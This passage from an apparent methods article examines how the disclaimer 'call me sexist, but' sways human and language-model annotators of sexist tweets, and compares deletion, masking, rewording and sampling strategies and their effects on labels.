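- the same line with a note that the tags came from AI
- the same tags already highlighted among the answer options

No one took part in more than one condition. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
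| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 most often when its labels were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

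Some labels became much more common when annotators saw a line of suggested tags. The majority found 19 excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, compared with four without the suggestions. A researcher using the labels made with suggestions would reach a different conclusion about what motivated people.

GPT-4 also looked far more accurate when it was scored against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the correct labels and adds fewer wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Showing annotators suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, raised that model's score from 0.44 to 0.79.

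Some of the new labels may have been better, because people choosing from 20 options without suggestions probably overlook some that apply. Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they hadn't stopped reading altogether. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions would have helped show how often workers accepted a label merely because it was suggested. Even if the new labels are better, a model's score is weak evidence of its accuracy when the "correct" answers come from people who have just seen the model's own.

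Suggested labels could also reintroduce the influence of a deleted cue phrase. Suppose a model labels the full tweet, "Call me sexist, but I would never let my wife carry the luggage," and workers then see the tweet without "Call me sexist, but", alongside the model's suggestion, "sexist". If the phrase affected the model's label, it can also affect the workers' labels, even though they never see it. To prevent this, researchers would have to remove the phrase before the model labels the tweet.

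### Whether language models react to the same cues

The phrase may affect a model's label differently from a person's. Models don't get bored or worry about being paid, but they learned from text written by people, and their answers depend on how the researcher sets up the task.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. They tested 12 task designs, which varied in whether they asked about hate speech and offensive language in separate prompts or together in either order, whether they showed the tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether they asked the model how confident it was. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each design.

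Repeating the same design with the same model gave nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Changing the design lowered the median to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range came from differences between models, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

Some of the average effects depend heavily on one weak model. Grouping six tweets in a prompt lowered the share of offensive labels by 5.9 points on average, but almost half of this came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose share fell by 20 points. The change for GPT-5.4 was close to zero. But GPT-5.4 still changed its most frequent label in at least one design for about 15% of tweets, so sensitivity to the design isn't confined to weak models.

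To compare models with people more fairly, Reiter and colleagues looked only at the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, since the human workers hadn't given any. Across designs, the hate speech share had a standard deviation of 5.1 points for models and 2.7 for people. For offensive language, the figures were 4.6 and 3.3. The designs were not identical, so these results don't prove that models are generally more sensitive to design.

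The models' labels also did not always shift in the same direction as people's. Showing both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the models' share by almost three. When a prompt contained both questions, putting the offensive language question first raised the share of tweets that models labelled as hate speech by three points on average, although two of the seven models shifted the other way. The same order lowered the share for people. An experiment on a language model is therefore a poor guide to how a layout will affect crowd workers.

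The wording of the question also affects how models label text. When Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 TikTok comments, it called 30.2% anti-immigrant when the prompt contained one broad question, and 21.8% when it contained the two questions that the annotators had answered. The second figure is close to the 21.7% that annotators found in their test comments, but this doesn't show that the model and the annotators applied the same standard, because the team had chosen the test comments to include more that the model had labelled anti-immigrant.

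In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) changed a cue in the text rather than in the task, which is closer to adding or deleting a disclaimer. They repeated an earlier experiment in which ten people had judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The original researchers had removed all references to parties and randomly added a party name to some statements, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The human coders judged statements to be more positive about immigration when the Greens were named and more negative when the far-right Freedom Party was named. The names of the two centrist parties had no clear effect.

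Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to two OpenAI models and two Llama models. Each model judged every statement with each of four party names and with no party name. On average, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2. Centrist party names also changed the models' labels, but not the human coders'.

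The researchers conclude that models rely on party names more than people do. The two OpenAI models were about 25 points more likely than people to label a Freedom Party statement negative. But they were also more likely than people to choose a negative label when no party was named, so only part of this difference comes from the cue.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. If the same is true of disclaimers, deleting them would be safer than telling a model to ignore them. However, the party names had no systematic effect on another 200 statements, which mostly concerned less divisive topics. The models seem to have used a party's name mainly when it suggested what the party would think. "Call me sexist, but" clearly suggests what kind of remark will follow, so it could well have a similar effect.

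The University of Zurich describes experiments by Germani and Spitale (2025) in which naming a text's source biased how models judged it. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label Bangla hate speech and changed the annotator identity assigned in the prompt, for example from male to female. They report widespread bias and strong sensitivity to small changes in the instructions. They count any change of label between identities as bias, although a model asked to answer as a woman may be imitating a real difference between women and men.

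None of these experiments tested disclaimers, but such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could put "call me sexist, but" back in front of the 1,280 stripped tweets and have a model label both versions in separate sessions, so that the first label can't affect the second. With four task designs and three runs of each, this would take 30,720 labels and cost about $33 per model at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2.

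The Cologne dataset has been public for years, so a model may have been trained on some of its tweets and their labels. The researcher should also include newly written remarks. The result would show whether researchers need to remove the phrase before using that model as an annotator, but not how strongly the phrase affects crowd workers.

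## Ways of removing cues before annotation

Researchers can keep "call me sexist, but" from swaying human or language-model annotators by deleting the phrase, replacing part of it with a placeholder, or rewording it. Any automatic rule for making these edits will damage some tweets. Researchers can also leave the phrase in and change how they collect the tweets or the labels.

### Deleting the phrase

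Samory and colleagues illustrate their deletion with one example. "Call me sexist, but please tell me why all women suck at driving" became "please tell me why all women suck at driving". They don't spell out a rule, but a short search pattern would do the job:

`\bcall me sexist,? but\b,?\s*`

The pattern matches "call me sexist" with or without a comma, then "but", then any comma or spaces that follow. A program deletes whatever matches, regardless of capitalization. The table shows the result for five invented tweets.

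| Tweet | After deletion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call me sexist, but I would never let my wife carry the luggage. | I would never let my wife carry the luggage. | Works as intended |
| Women can't park, call me sexist but it's true. | Women can't park, it's true. | Readable, little lost |
| Call me sexist or whatever, but girls can't tell jokes. | (unchanged) | Cue remains |
| Any man who says "call me sexist, but" is about to explain my own job to me. | Any man who says "" is about to explain my own job to me. | Critic's target disappears |
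| You can call me sexist, but women drivers scare me. | You can women drivers scare me. | No longer a sentence |

The broken sentence is easy to repair by adding common lead-ins such as "you can" and "go ahead and" to the pattern. The critic's tweet is harder to repair because she is writing about the phrase itself. Without it, a worker can't tell that she is mocking sexism.

Sarcasm researchers often collect tweets by searching for the hashtag "#sarcasm", but some people use it to talk about sarcasm, as in "I wish there was a #sarcasm font", an example from *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022). To exclude such tweets, *#SarcasmDetection is soooo general!* (2018) keeps a tweet only if nothing but other hashtags follows the search hashtag, and then deletes that hashtag. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) uses a similar filter, which excludes tweets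 like "#sarcasm is something that I love".

One way to remove the cue "call me sexist, but" is to delete it only at the start of a tweet. Checking tweets with the phrase elsewhere by hand is safer than discarding them, because many may come from critics, and discarding those would make the dataset look more sexist than the search results were.

Catching the variant "call me sexist or whatever, but" requires a looser pattern. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), a study of how language models recognise emotions, describes a rule for hiding the emotion word when writers name their own feelings. It allows up to three extra words on either side of "feel" or "am", so it catches "I have felt extremely angry". The same allowance between "sexist" and "but" would catch "or whatever", "if you like" and "all you want". But it would also reduce "Call me sexist again. Nothing but lies from you" to "lies from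 you", unless the pattern cannot match across a full stop.

The emotion rule has exceptions to prevent such mistakes. It does not remove the emotion word if a pronoun, noun or verb comes between "feel" and that word, as in "I feel he was sad". This exception would be wrong for the disclaimer, because "if you like" contains a pronoun and a verb. Researchers therefore need to write exceptions for each cue. Even with these exceptions, the emotion researchers reviewed the posts by hand afterwards. A similar review of 1,280 stripped tweets would take less than two hours at five seconds per tweet.

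A search for the exact phrase would normally miss "call me sexist or whatever, but", so the looser pattern matters mainly for datasets collected in other ways. It would also catch a variant that follows the exact phrase in the same tweet.

Even a perfect rule can leave signs of the deletion. The Cologne team's example starts with a lower-case "please", and a worker who sees many such openings may guess that words are missing. Capitalising the first letter helps hide the deletion. Other cues may remain at the end of the tweet, such as "there, I said it" or "#sorrynotsorry".

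*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* is too optimistic in arguing that deleting "call me sexist, but" should cause no systematic bias because the team deleted it from every tweet. The phrase matters more in some tweets than in others. "Women are worse drivers than men" means much the same without it, but a tweet about luggage may lose the only sign that the speaker is generalising about women. The team also combined these tweets with older datasets that other researchers had collected using different keywords and hashtags. It describes no similar clean-up for those datasets, so cues like "#adaywithoutwomen" stayed in.

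### When to delete a search hashtag

Researchers can delete a cue before annotators see the text or only before releasing the data. In *SemEval-2014 Task 9*, Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues (2014) deleted "#sarcasm" from tweets before Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each tweet was definitely sarcastic, probably sarcastic or not sarcastic. This is a close precedent for the Cologne team's procedure.

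Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018) collected 3,000 tweets with "#irony", "#sarcasm" or "#not" for *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, a competition on detecting irony. The annotators saw the hashtags, but the researchers deleted them before releasing the data, so the competitors received different texts from the ones the annotators had labelled. *NIHRIO at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), by one of the competing teams, gives the example "Thanks for the spoiler!!!! #not", which is ironic with the hashtag but probably sincere without it. Van Hee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing 174 ambiguous tweets from the 958 in the test set, but they left the training set as it was.

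In another example from their paper, deletion reverses the meaning. "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy" is a sincere complaint, and the annotators labelled it "not ironic". Without "#not", it ends in "happy" and sounds ironic. A rule that deleted only hashtags at the end of a tweet would have kept "#not", because "happy" follows it.

*IIIDYT at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), by one of the competing teams, lists the words the team deleted to clean the data, including plain "not" as well as the hashtag "#not". Deleting "not" turns "I am not happy" into "I am happy". If a cue is also a common word, the removal rule needs to consider its position or the hash sign.

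In *Human and System Perspectives on the Expression of Irony*, Maladry, Cignarella and colleagues (2024) had ironic tweets relabelled without their hashtags. The original annotators had considered the hashtag essential for recognising the irony in 52% of these tweets, but only 28% were unrecognisable as ironic without it. The new annotators saw only tweets that others had already labelled ironic, which may have made them readier to find irony. Still, the gap suggests that hiding a cue is a better way to test whether it matters than asking annotators.

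### Hiding a word behind a placeholder

Masking replaces a word with a placeholder. The sentence usually stays grammatical, as in "You can call me [HIDDEN], but women drivers scare me." However, most workers would guess the missing word if the answer options on the page were all about sexism.

In a 2018 competition, the rest of a tweet often revealed the emotion expressed by a word that had been removed. Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018), in *IEST*, searched Twitter for emotion words followed by "that", "because" or "when", and replaced the emotion word with a placeholder. Competitors built programs to identify which of six emotions the missing word had expressed. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.17. *Amobee at IEST 2018* (2018), which describes the winning program, reports that people scored 0.45 on a sample of the tweets. The winning program scored 0.71.

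The replacement rule also failed to check for a space before the emotion word, so "unhappy" could become "un" followed by the placeholder, with "joy" as the correct label. *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018) reports that this pattern helped its program identify joy. It suggests replacing the whole of "unhappy" and labelling such tweets sad or angry.

A placeholder can itself become a cue if it appears in only some of the texts. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) hid emotion words, such as "angry" in "I feel angry at my brother for breaking my bike", in 28 of 300 descriptions of personal experiences. The paper tested language models, but a human annotator would also see that those 28 writers had named their emotion. If the Cologne team had masked "sexist" in its tweets and mixed them with its older sets, 60% of the tweets with a placeholder would have been sexist, compared with 1% of the older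 non-sexist set. Workers could have learned to rely on the placeholder. Adding placeholders to some of the other tweets would weaken the link but make those tweets harder to read.

What masking removes also depends on the kind of word:

- User names usually matter little. The Cologne team replaced them with "MENTION" and shortened surnames to an initial to protect people's privacy. But an insult aimed at a well-known woman may no longer be recognisable as an insult to a woman.
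- Slurs are harder. "[SLUR]" hides how harsh the word is and whether the speaker has reclaimed it, and it tells workers that the researcher considers the word a slur. This may influence them more than the word itself would.
- Group names are often essential. Nobody can say whether "[GROUP] can't park" is sexist without knowing whether the group is women or tourists.

No one seems to have measured how such placeholders affect annotators. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled for emotion, masks names and religious terms only in the released data. Annotators saw the original comments, so the placeholders could not affect their labels. However, as with the irony hashtags, the labels describe a slightly different text from the one researchers download.

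### Rewording the text

Researchers can also replace a disclaimer with one that doesn't name the label, such as "You may disagree, but". The luggage tweet would still show that the speaker expects an objection, and the sentence would stay whole. But the new phrase is still a warning to the worker that something objectionable may follow, so the replacement would help only to the extent that the word "sexist" causes the problem. It also adds words that the speaker never wrote.

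The Cologne team did have workers rewrite tweets, but for the opposite purpose. Its minimal edits were meant to change the correct label, whereas cue removal is meant to preserve the message. The procedure went as follows:

1. Workers received a text that others had labelled sexist. They also saw whether the problem was its content or its phrasing, and which category most workers had chosen.
2. They changed as little as possible to make it non-sexist while keeping it coherent. One example turns "women are usually not as smart as men" into "women are usually as smart as men", and another replaces "smart" with "tall".
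3. They earned 20 cents for each edit. The team had first shown them examples and checked that they understood the task.
4. Other workers labelled the edited texts, and the team discarded the 2.3% that they still judged sexist.

The team wanted pairs of original and edited texts for testing and training classifiers. It only turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones, because it considered the reverse unethical. It obtained edits for 765 of the 773 sexist tweets from the phrase search, and 1,134 edits of these tweets passed the check. Across all sources, 2,247 edits passed. If five workers checked each edit at the usual six cents, writing and checking cost 50 cents per edit, or about $1,100 in total.

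Step 4 has no equivalent in cue removal. A minimal edit succeeds if it changes the label, which five workers can easily check. When researchers remove a cue, a changed label could mean that they removed a bias or part of the message. To tell which, they would have to ask readers whether the speaker is making the same claim in both versions.

Language models can write edits more cheaply, but their edits also need checking. *People Make Better Edits* compares several programs that tried to make sexist texts non-sexist. Polyjuice, an older editing program, returned nothing for 553 of 1,244 texts, and it turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not like female managers teachers". ChatGPT produced "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", which removes the sexism but rewrites much of the sentence. A model that rewords a disclaimer might also soften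 the remark after it, so researchers should give it only the disclaimer to change and copy the rest of the tweet unaltered.

### Keeping the phrase and changing the procedure

Researchers can collect labels for both versions of each tweet, with and without the cue phrase, by assigning workers at random to one version. The experiment proposed earlier uses this design, but it also works as an ordinary labelling procedure. Each tweet then has two labels, and users of the dataset can choose the one that fits their purpose. With five judgements per version at six cents each, labelling 1,280 tweets would cost $768, compared with $384 for one version.

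Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *Emotion Intensities in Tweets*, did something similar with emotion hashtags such as "#angry". They copied 1,030 tweets that ended in such a hashtag, deleted it from the copies, and had workers judge both versions. Workers saw four tweets at a time and picked the speakers with the most and the least intense emotion. A tweet's score was the share of times workers picked it as the most intense minus the share they picked it as the least intense, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each tweet appeared in eight different groups of four, and three workers judged each group, so each score came from 24 judgements.

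The average intensity was 0.58 with the hashtag and 0.47 without it. Deleting the hashtag lowered the score for 78.6% of the tweets and raised it for 17.8%, though some of these changes must be noise. The researchers noticed that the hashtag made little difference when the rest of the tweet already showed the emotion clearly.

Like the seven-point scales suggested earlier, this kind of score would show changes in the sexism data that yes-or-no labels don't capture. For both versions of 1,280 tweets, the method needs 15,360 answers, compared with 12,800 yes-or-no judgements, and each answer takes longer because the worker has to read four tweets. The method also ranks tweets only against each other, so researchers would still have to decide what score counts as sexist.

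Another option is to have the same worker label the stripped tweet first and then the full one. This shows which workers change their answers, and they can explain why. But after a few tweets, workers will assume that every stripped tweet started with "call me sexist, but", and the phrase will influence their answers to the stripped tweets too. Workers should therefore finish all the stripped tweets before they see any full ones.

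Even then, the second answers may differ for reasons other than the missing phrase. Kern and colleagues, for example, found fewer "yes" answers on a second pass. Some workers should see the stripped version both times, to show how much answers change when the phrase is never present. Workers may also repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect of removing the phrase.

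Researchers could also leave the phrase in and ask about it separately. Neither of the Cologne team's two lists, for content and phrasing, covers the disclaimer. A third question, such as "Does the speaker expect others to call this sexist?", would let workers record what they noticed without using the sexism label for it. It is not known whether this would make the label less sensitive to the phrase. It could make the label more sensitive by drawing attention to the phrase, so the question should come last.

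Finally, researchers can avoid depending on one phrase. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez searched for 50 to 100 terms per emotion and kept at most 50 tweets per term, with no more than one from each user. With a limit of 50, "call me sexist, but" could have supplied at most 4% of a set of 1,280 tweets. Van Hee and colleagues added 1,792 non-ironic tweets without irony hashtags, written by the same users, to get equal numbers of ironic and non-ironic tweets.

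Varied sampling leaves the phrase in the tweets that contain it, but workers who rarely see it have less chance to learn that it predicts the label. The main drawback is a lower yield. If 27% of the tweets were sexist, as in the older benevolent set, finding 1,000 sexist tweets would cost about $1,110, compared with $500 at the phrase search's 60% yield.

The table compares the methods for 1,280 tweets, with five judgements per version at six cents each, before platform fees.

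| Method | Cost | Meaning lost | Cues left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $384, plus about two hours of checking | The speaker's awareness of how the remark sounds, and sometimes the grammar | Variants, hashtags, abrupt openings |
| Masking "sexist" | $384 | Little, if workers guess the word | The placeholder and the rest of the disclaimer |
| Neutral rewording by workers at 20 cents | $640 | The specific charge that the speaker expects | A warning that people may object |
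| Random assignment to both versions | $768 | None in the full version | The phrase, in half the judgements |
| Stripped text first, then full text | Up to $768 | None in the second answer | The phrase, in the second answer |
| Separate question about the disclaimer | $384, or more if the extra question raises pay | None | The phrase, in every tweet |
| Many search terms | $384, but with fewer sexist tweets | None | Many different cues, each in a few tweets |

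Combining deletion with random assignment seems the best value for most projects. Researchers would delete the phrase at the start of tweets, check the rest by hand, and have other randomly chosen workers label the full version of 200 randomly chosen tweets. The extra 1,000 judgements would cost $60 and, under the earlier assumptions, be just about enough to detect a ten-point effect. Researchers should also store the deleted words in a separate column, so anyone who disagrees with the deletion can undo it.

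## What removal does to the labels

Deleting "call me sexist, but" stops the phrase from swaying workers but can also change what their labels mean. Fröhling, Sen and Soldner argue in *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* that deletion should cause "no systematic bias" because the team deleted the phrase from every tweet.

Their template included questions about whether any information was missing from individual items and whether that could cause a bias. The argument is a sound answer to those questions. Missing information distorts a comparison when only some items lack it, and deleting the phrase everywhere prevents this. If the team had deleted it only from tweets that opened with it, workers would have seen the cue in the rest, and part of the difference in labels would have come from the cue.

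But deleting the same words from every tweet affects some tweets more than others, as the luggage tweet showed. Similarly, if a school abolishes oral exams for everyone, the pupils who speak better than they write lose the most marks.

### A label with the phrase and a label without it

For any tweet, let Y(1) be the share of workers who would call it sexist if they saw the phrase, and Y(0) the share who would if they didn't. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because a project that shows only one version of a tweet observes only one of them. The Cologne team observed Y(0). The priming effect for a single tweet is then

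shift = Y(1) − Y(0)

The team's labels measure Y(0), how workers judge the remaining text, so they are unbiased by definition for a researcher who wants to know that. If the researcher instead wants Y(1), how workers judge the tweet as its author posted it, every label is off by the shift. Both conclusions hold whatever the team did to the other tweets.

Equal treatment matters only when someone compares tweets with each other. For two tweets, A and B,

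gap without the phrase = gap with the phrase − (shift for A − shift for B)

If the two shifts are equal, the bracket is zero and the comparison gives the same result with or without the phrase. The same holds for the averages of two groups of tweets. So the argument in the documentation relies on the unstated assumption that the phrase affects all the tweets about equally.

That assumption fails for the following invented set of 100 tweets. Eighty are plain statements, such as "women are worse drivers than men". The other 20 depend on the phrase for their meaning, like the tweet about the luggage.

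| Kind of tweet | Tweets | Y(1) | Y(0) | "Sexist" labels with the phrase | "Sexist" labels without it | Labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| Dependent on the phrase | 20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 88 | 74 | 14 |

The phrase-dependent tweets make up a fifth of the set but account for 10 of the 14 lost labels. With the phrase present, plain tweets are 10 percentage points more likely than phrase-dependent ones to be labelled "sexist", and removing the phrase widens this gap to 55 points.

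These counts assume one worker per tweet. With a majority vote among five, the total falls from about 98 to 81. About 16 of the 17 lost labels come from the phrase-dependent tweets, because the drop from 90% to 85% in the other tweets hardly ever changes a majority.

Equal shifts are unlikely even if the phrase influences workers in the same way every time. Suppose it always multiplies the odds of a "sexist" label by about 1.6, as it does for the plain tweets in the example. Removing it from a tweet that half the workers call sexist would then lower that share to 39%, a drop of 11 points instead of 5. The order of the tweets would stay the same, so ranking them is safer than counting how many pass a threshold.

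Samory and colleagues report that stereotypes and comparisons were the most common kind of sexism in the tweets from the phrase search, ahead of expectations about behaviour. A stereotype usually makes sense by itself, but an expectation about behaviour may depend on the deleted phrase, as in the luggage tweet. If deletion caused annotators to miss more expectations than stereotypes, it exaggerated the lead of stereotypes, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

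### Separating bias from meaning

The shift may be partly bias and partly a better understanding of the speaker. Someone who wants labels that reflect the speaker's meaning but not the priming is looking for

Y(0) + meaning, which equals Y(1) − bias

Deleting the phrase removes its meaning along with the bias it introduces. Suppose that in the invented set, bias accounts for 5 points for every tweet, and meaning accounts for the remaining 45 points for the phrase-dependent tweets. The right total is then 83 sexist tweets. Deleting the phrase gives 74 and keeping it gives 88, so keeping it comes closer, even though deletion gives exactly the right share for 80 of the 100 tweets. But if all 50 points for the phrase-dependent tweets are bias, deletion gives the right share for every tweet.

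The Cologne pilot can't settle which is closer to the truth, because its result fits both versions of the example.

Removing a bias can also make labels less accurate if the bias was offsetting another error. The Cologne team's workers sometimes missed benevolent sexism in the questionnaire statements. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat argue in *Subjective Isms?* (2024) that annotators often don't recognise flattering stereotypes as harmful, and that people avoid applying a word like "sexist" to opinions they share. A worker who thinks men should carry the bags may therefore label the luggage tweet "not sexist", contrary to the codebook. The cue phrase could push that worker to the correct label, though for a bad reason.

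### Studies that labelled both versions

No one seems to have published labels for the same sexist or toxic texts before and after removing a disclaimer. The closest complete comparison is by Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, who had workers judge 1,030 tweets with and without an emotion hashtag such as "#angry".

In their results, deletion lowered some tweets' intensity scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised others by an average of 0.08. Much of this variation between tweets could be noise, since each score rests on only 24 judgements. By a rough calculation, if deletion had lowered the true intensity of every tweet by the same 0.11, chance would still have made about 15% of the scores rise, compared with the 17.8% that did.

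The differences between emotions are harder to attribute to chance. The average score fell by 0.09 for joy and by 0.16 for sadness, but workers judged each emotion separately, so the two scales may not match exactly. Deleting the hashtag had the most effect on tweets whose emotion was unclear without it, and the phrase-dependent tweets in the invented example resemble these.

Deleting a cue sometimes raised a score instead of lowering it, though the example here is a single tweet. The tweet complained about a rude cashier and ended in "#terrible", and its fear score rose from 0.31 to 0.48 when the hashtag was removed. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez suggest that a speaker who openly passes judgement seems less afraid.

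The scoring method in that study also shows how removing a cue from every text can hide a shift in the labels. The scores only compare tweets with each other, so they always average 0.5 across a whole set. The researchers could see the drop only because the set included tweets with and without hashtags. If they had deleted the hashtags from every tweet, the average would have stayed at 0.5 whatever the hashtags had contributed.

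Irony researchers have tried to identify which texts depend on a cue. For *Monday mornings are my fave :) #not* (2016), Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste had annotators mark whether a hashtag such as "#sarcasm" was necessary to recognise the irony. Annotators agreed fairly well on this (kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.72 for whether the tweet was ironic at all). A similar question about the disclaimer would let researchers flag phrase-dependent tweets with little extra work. However, it would flag too many tweets if people overestimate their need for the cue as much as Maladry and colleagues found with irony.

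One option is to discard the flagged tweets, as Van Hee and colleagues did for the test set of their 2018 competition. The class counts in *NIHRIO at SemEval-2018 Task 3* show that all 174 discarded tweets were ironic and of one type, in which the speaker praises something bad or the reverse. The test set lost 36% of its ironic tweets and none of its non-ironic ones, so the ironic share fell from 51% to 40%. Discarding phrase-dependent tweets from a sexism dataset would probably remove the subtlest ones in the same way.

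Keeping tweets whose irony is unrecognisable without the hashtag also causes a problem, because the remaining text doesn't support their label. When a participant objected on the competition's forum to labels made with the hashtags in view, Van Hee and colleagues replied that the test set no longer contained such tweets, but the training set still did. If it contained them at the same rate, about 700 of its 1,911 ironic tweets had an unsupported label.

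A third approach is to delete the cues and then relabel, but some projects relabel only part of the data. In *MMSD2.0*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2023) corrected a set of 24,635 tweets with images, in which the label "sarcastic" had come from a hashtag used by the tweet's author. They deleted all hashtags and emoji, which were much more common in one class than in the other. They then had people recheck only the 14,075 tweets labelled "not sarcastic", reasoning that a tweet can be sarcastic without a sarcasm hashtag.

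The labels of about 1,090 of those tweets changed to "sarcastic". No label could change the other way, because nobody rechecked the 10,560 sarcastic tweets after deleting their hashtags and emoji. If a tenth of these were no longer recognisably sarcastic, about as many errors would have remained in the data as were corrected.

With the Cologne data, too, it would be a mistake to relabel only the 507 tweets that workers called not sexist. These must include any tweet that lost a "sexist" label through deletion, and relabelling them with the phrase restored would cost only $152. But this could only find labels that change to "sexist", some of them by chance. Relabelling all 1,280 would cost $384 and would also reveal tweets that look less sexist with the phrase. As before, some workers should relabel the stripped versions for comparison.

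### New errors that deletion can cause

Evidence from hashtags makes some of these errors plausible for disclaimers, but nobody has measured any of them for a disclaimer.

| Possible error | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The remark loses an implied meaning | Too few "sexist" labels | Measured for emotion hashtags |
| A joke loses its set-up | Too many "sexist" labels | Measured for irony hashtags, as a loss of recognisable irony |
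| Deletion leaves an unclear fragment | Too few "sexist" labels | Argument only |
| A variant of the phrase survives | Too many "sexist" labels in a few tweets | Published examples of variants, but no measured effect |
| Stripped tweets join untouched ones | Misleading comparisons between sources | Documented for the Cologne data, but no measured effect |
| The search found unusual tweets | Labels that describe ordinary tweets poorly | Measured for sarcasm hashtags, as a difference in style |

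The irony literature distinguishes irony markers from irony factors, which is useful for understanding the first two errors. *With 1 follower I must be AWESOME :P* (2018) applies this distinction to social media. A marker alerts the reader to irony that would be there without it, whereas a factor is part of what makes the text ironic, so removing it destroys the irony. The survey *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016) gives an example of a factor, the "#not" in a tweet that otherwise reads "I love bland food". "Call me sexist, but" is only a marker in front of "women are worse drivers than men", though it is closer to a factor in the luggage tweet.

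Removal can cause the opposite error with jokes, making them look sexist. In the invented tweet "Call me sexist, but women are terrible at being paid the same as men", the opening makes the tweet a parody of people who talk like this. Without it, a worker who reads quickly may see only "women are terrible at" and choose "stereotype". Many ironic tweets do not have this problem. The earlier example about a sister's pay remains harmless after deletion, and a worker is less likely to mislabel it once the word "sexist" is gone.

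Workers puzzled by a fragment can choose "maybe sexist", which Pandya and colleagues count as not sexist, so confusion lowers the share labelled sexist. The team released each worker's answers, so anyone could check whether workers chose this option more often for tweets with cue phrases removed than for the older, unaltered ones. A difference would only suggest that the removal confused workers, because the tweets' sources also differ in topic and style.

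Search patterns cannot catch some variants of the phrase. Pandya and colleagues quote a post from another sexism dataset that argues men should be police officers and women should not, and ends with "If that makes me a bad guy, so be it." The writer accepts a charge, as someone who writes "call me sexist" does, but doesn't name it. All three annotators chose a sexist category. The opinion is so plain that the ending probably didn't affect their labels, but a similar ending could affect the labels for a vaguer remark.

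### Stripped tweets among untouched ones

The released Cologne dataset contains 13,631 items, including the workers' edits and the questionnaire statements. Items from the phrase search make up 18% of the total but 44% of those labelled sexist. Deleting the phrase from every tweet that contained it therefore affects the dataset unevenly, because the other items never had the phrase and kept whatever cues they had.

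Fröhling, Sen and Soldner partly recognise this. Answering a different question, about combining sources, they write that differences in collection and pre-processing may leave artefacts in the data. They are somewhat reassured that the team used one codebook and collected new labels for all the sources. This made workers apply the same definition to every source, but the kind of text still differed between sources.

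The 60% sexist share for the phrase search comes from tweets without their most obvious cue, while the lower shares for the hostile and benevolent sets come from tweets that kept their cues. If the phrase raises the share of "sexist" labels, as the pilot found, the gap between these sources would be wider for the tweets as people posted them.

Deletion also affected which tweets the team's workers rewrote, because they wrote minimal edits only for tweets that others had labelled sexist after deletion. A tweet that needed the phrase to seem sexist would usually not have been labelled sexist, so no one would have edited it. The published pairs of sexist and non-sexist texts therefore probably contain too many blunt remarks and too few like the one about the luggage.

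### Why stripped tweets differ from ordinary ones

Deleting the cue phrase changes what workers read, but the tweets still come from a search for that phrase. People who write "call me sexist, but" have chosen a remark they expect others to find sexist, and they may word it differently because they have announced it.

In *Signaling sarcasm*, a study of about 406,000 Dutch tweets with sarcasm hashtags, Kunneman, Liebrecht and colleagues report that writers who used a hashtag used fewer other signs of sarcasm, such as exclamations. Removing the hashtag therefore leaves a tweet with fewer clues than a sarcastic tweet that never had one. The study doesn't show that the hashtag caused the difference. Some writers may have added one because they noticed that the tweet sounded sincere.

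Disclaimers could work similarly. Someone who has written "call me sexist, but" may not bother to add "typical woman", so the stripped tweet would look milder than other tweets expressing the same opinion. The disclaimer may also have the opposite effect and encourage people to be blunter than usual. To find out, researchers could collect tweets on the same topics without searching for the phrase and compare their wording with that of the stripped tweets. Restoring the phrase wouldn't help, because the tweets would still all come from people who use disclaimers.

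### The opinion or the whole utterance

Whether Y(0) is the right quantity depends on what researchers think a sexism label should describe. On one view, it should describe only the opinion. "Women are worse drivers than men" is the same claim with or without an apology, a boast or a disclaimer in front of it, so it should get the same label. Otherwise, two statements of the same prejudice get different labels because one writer was more open about how it would sound.

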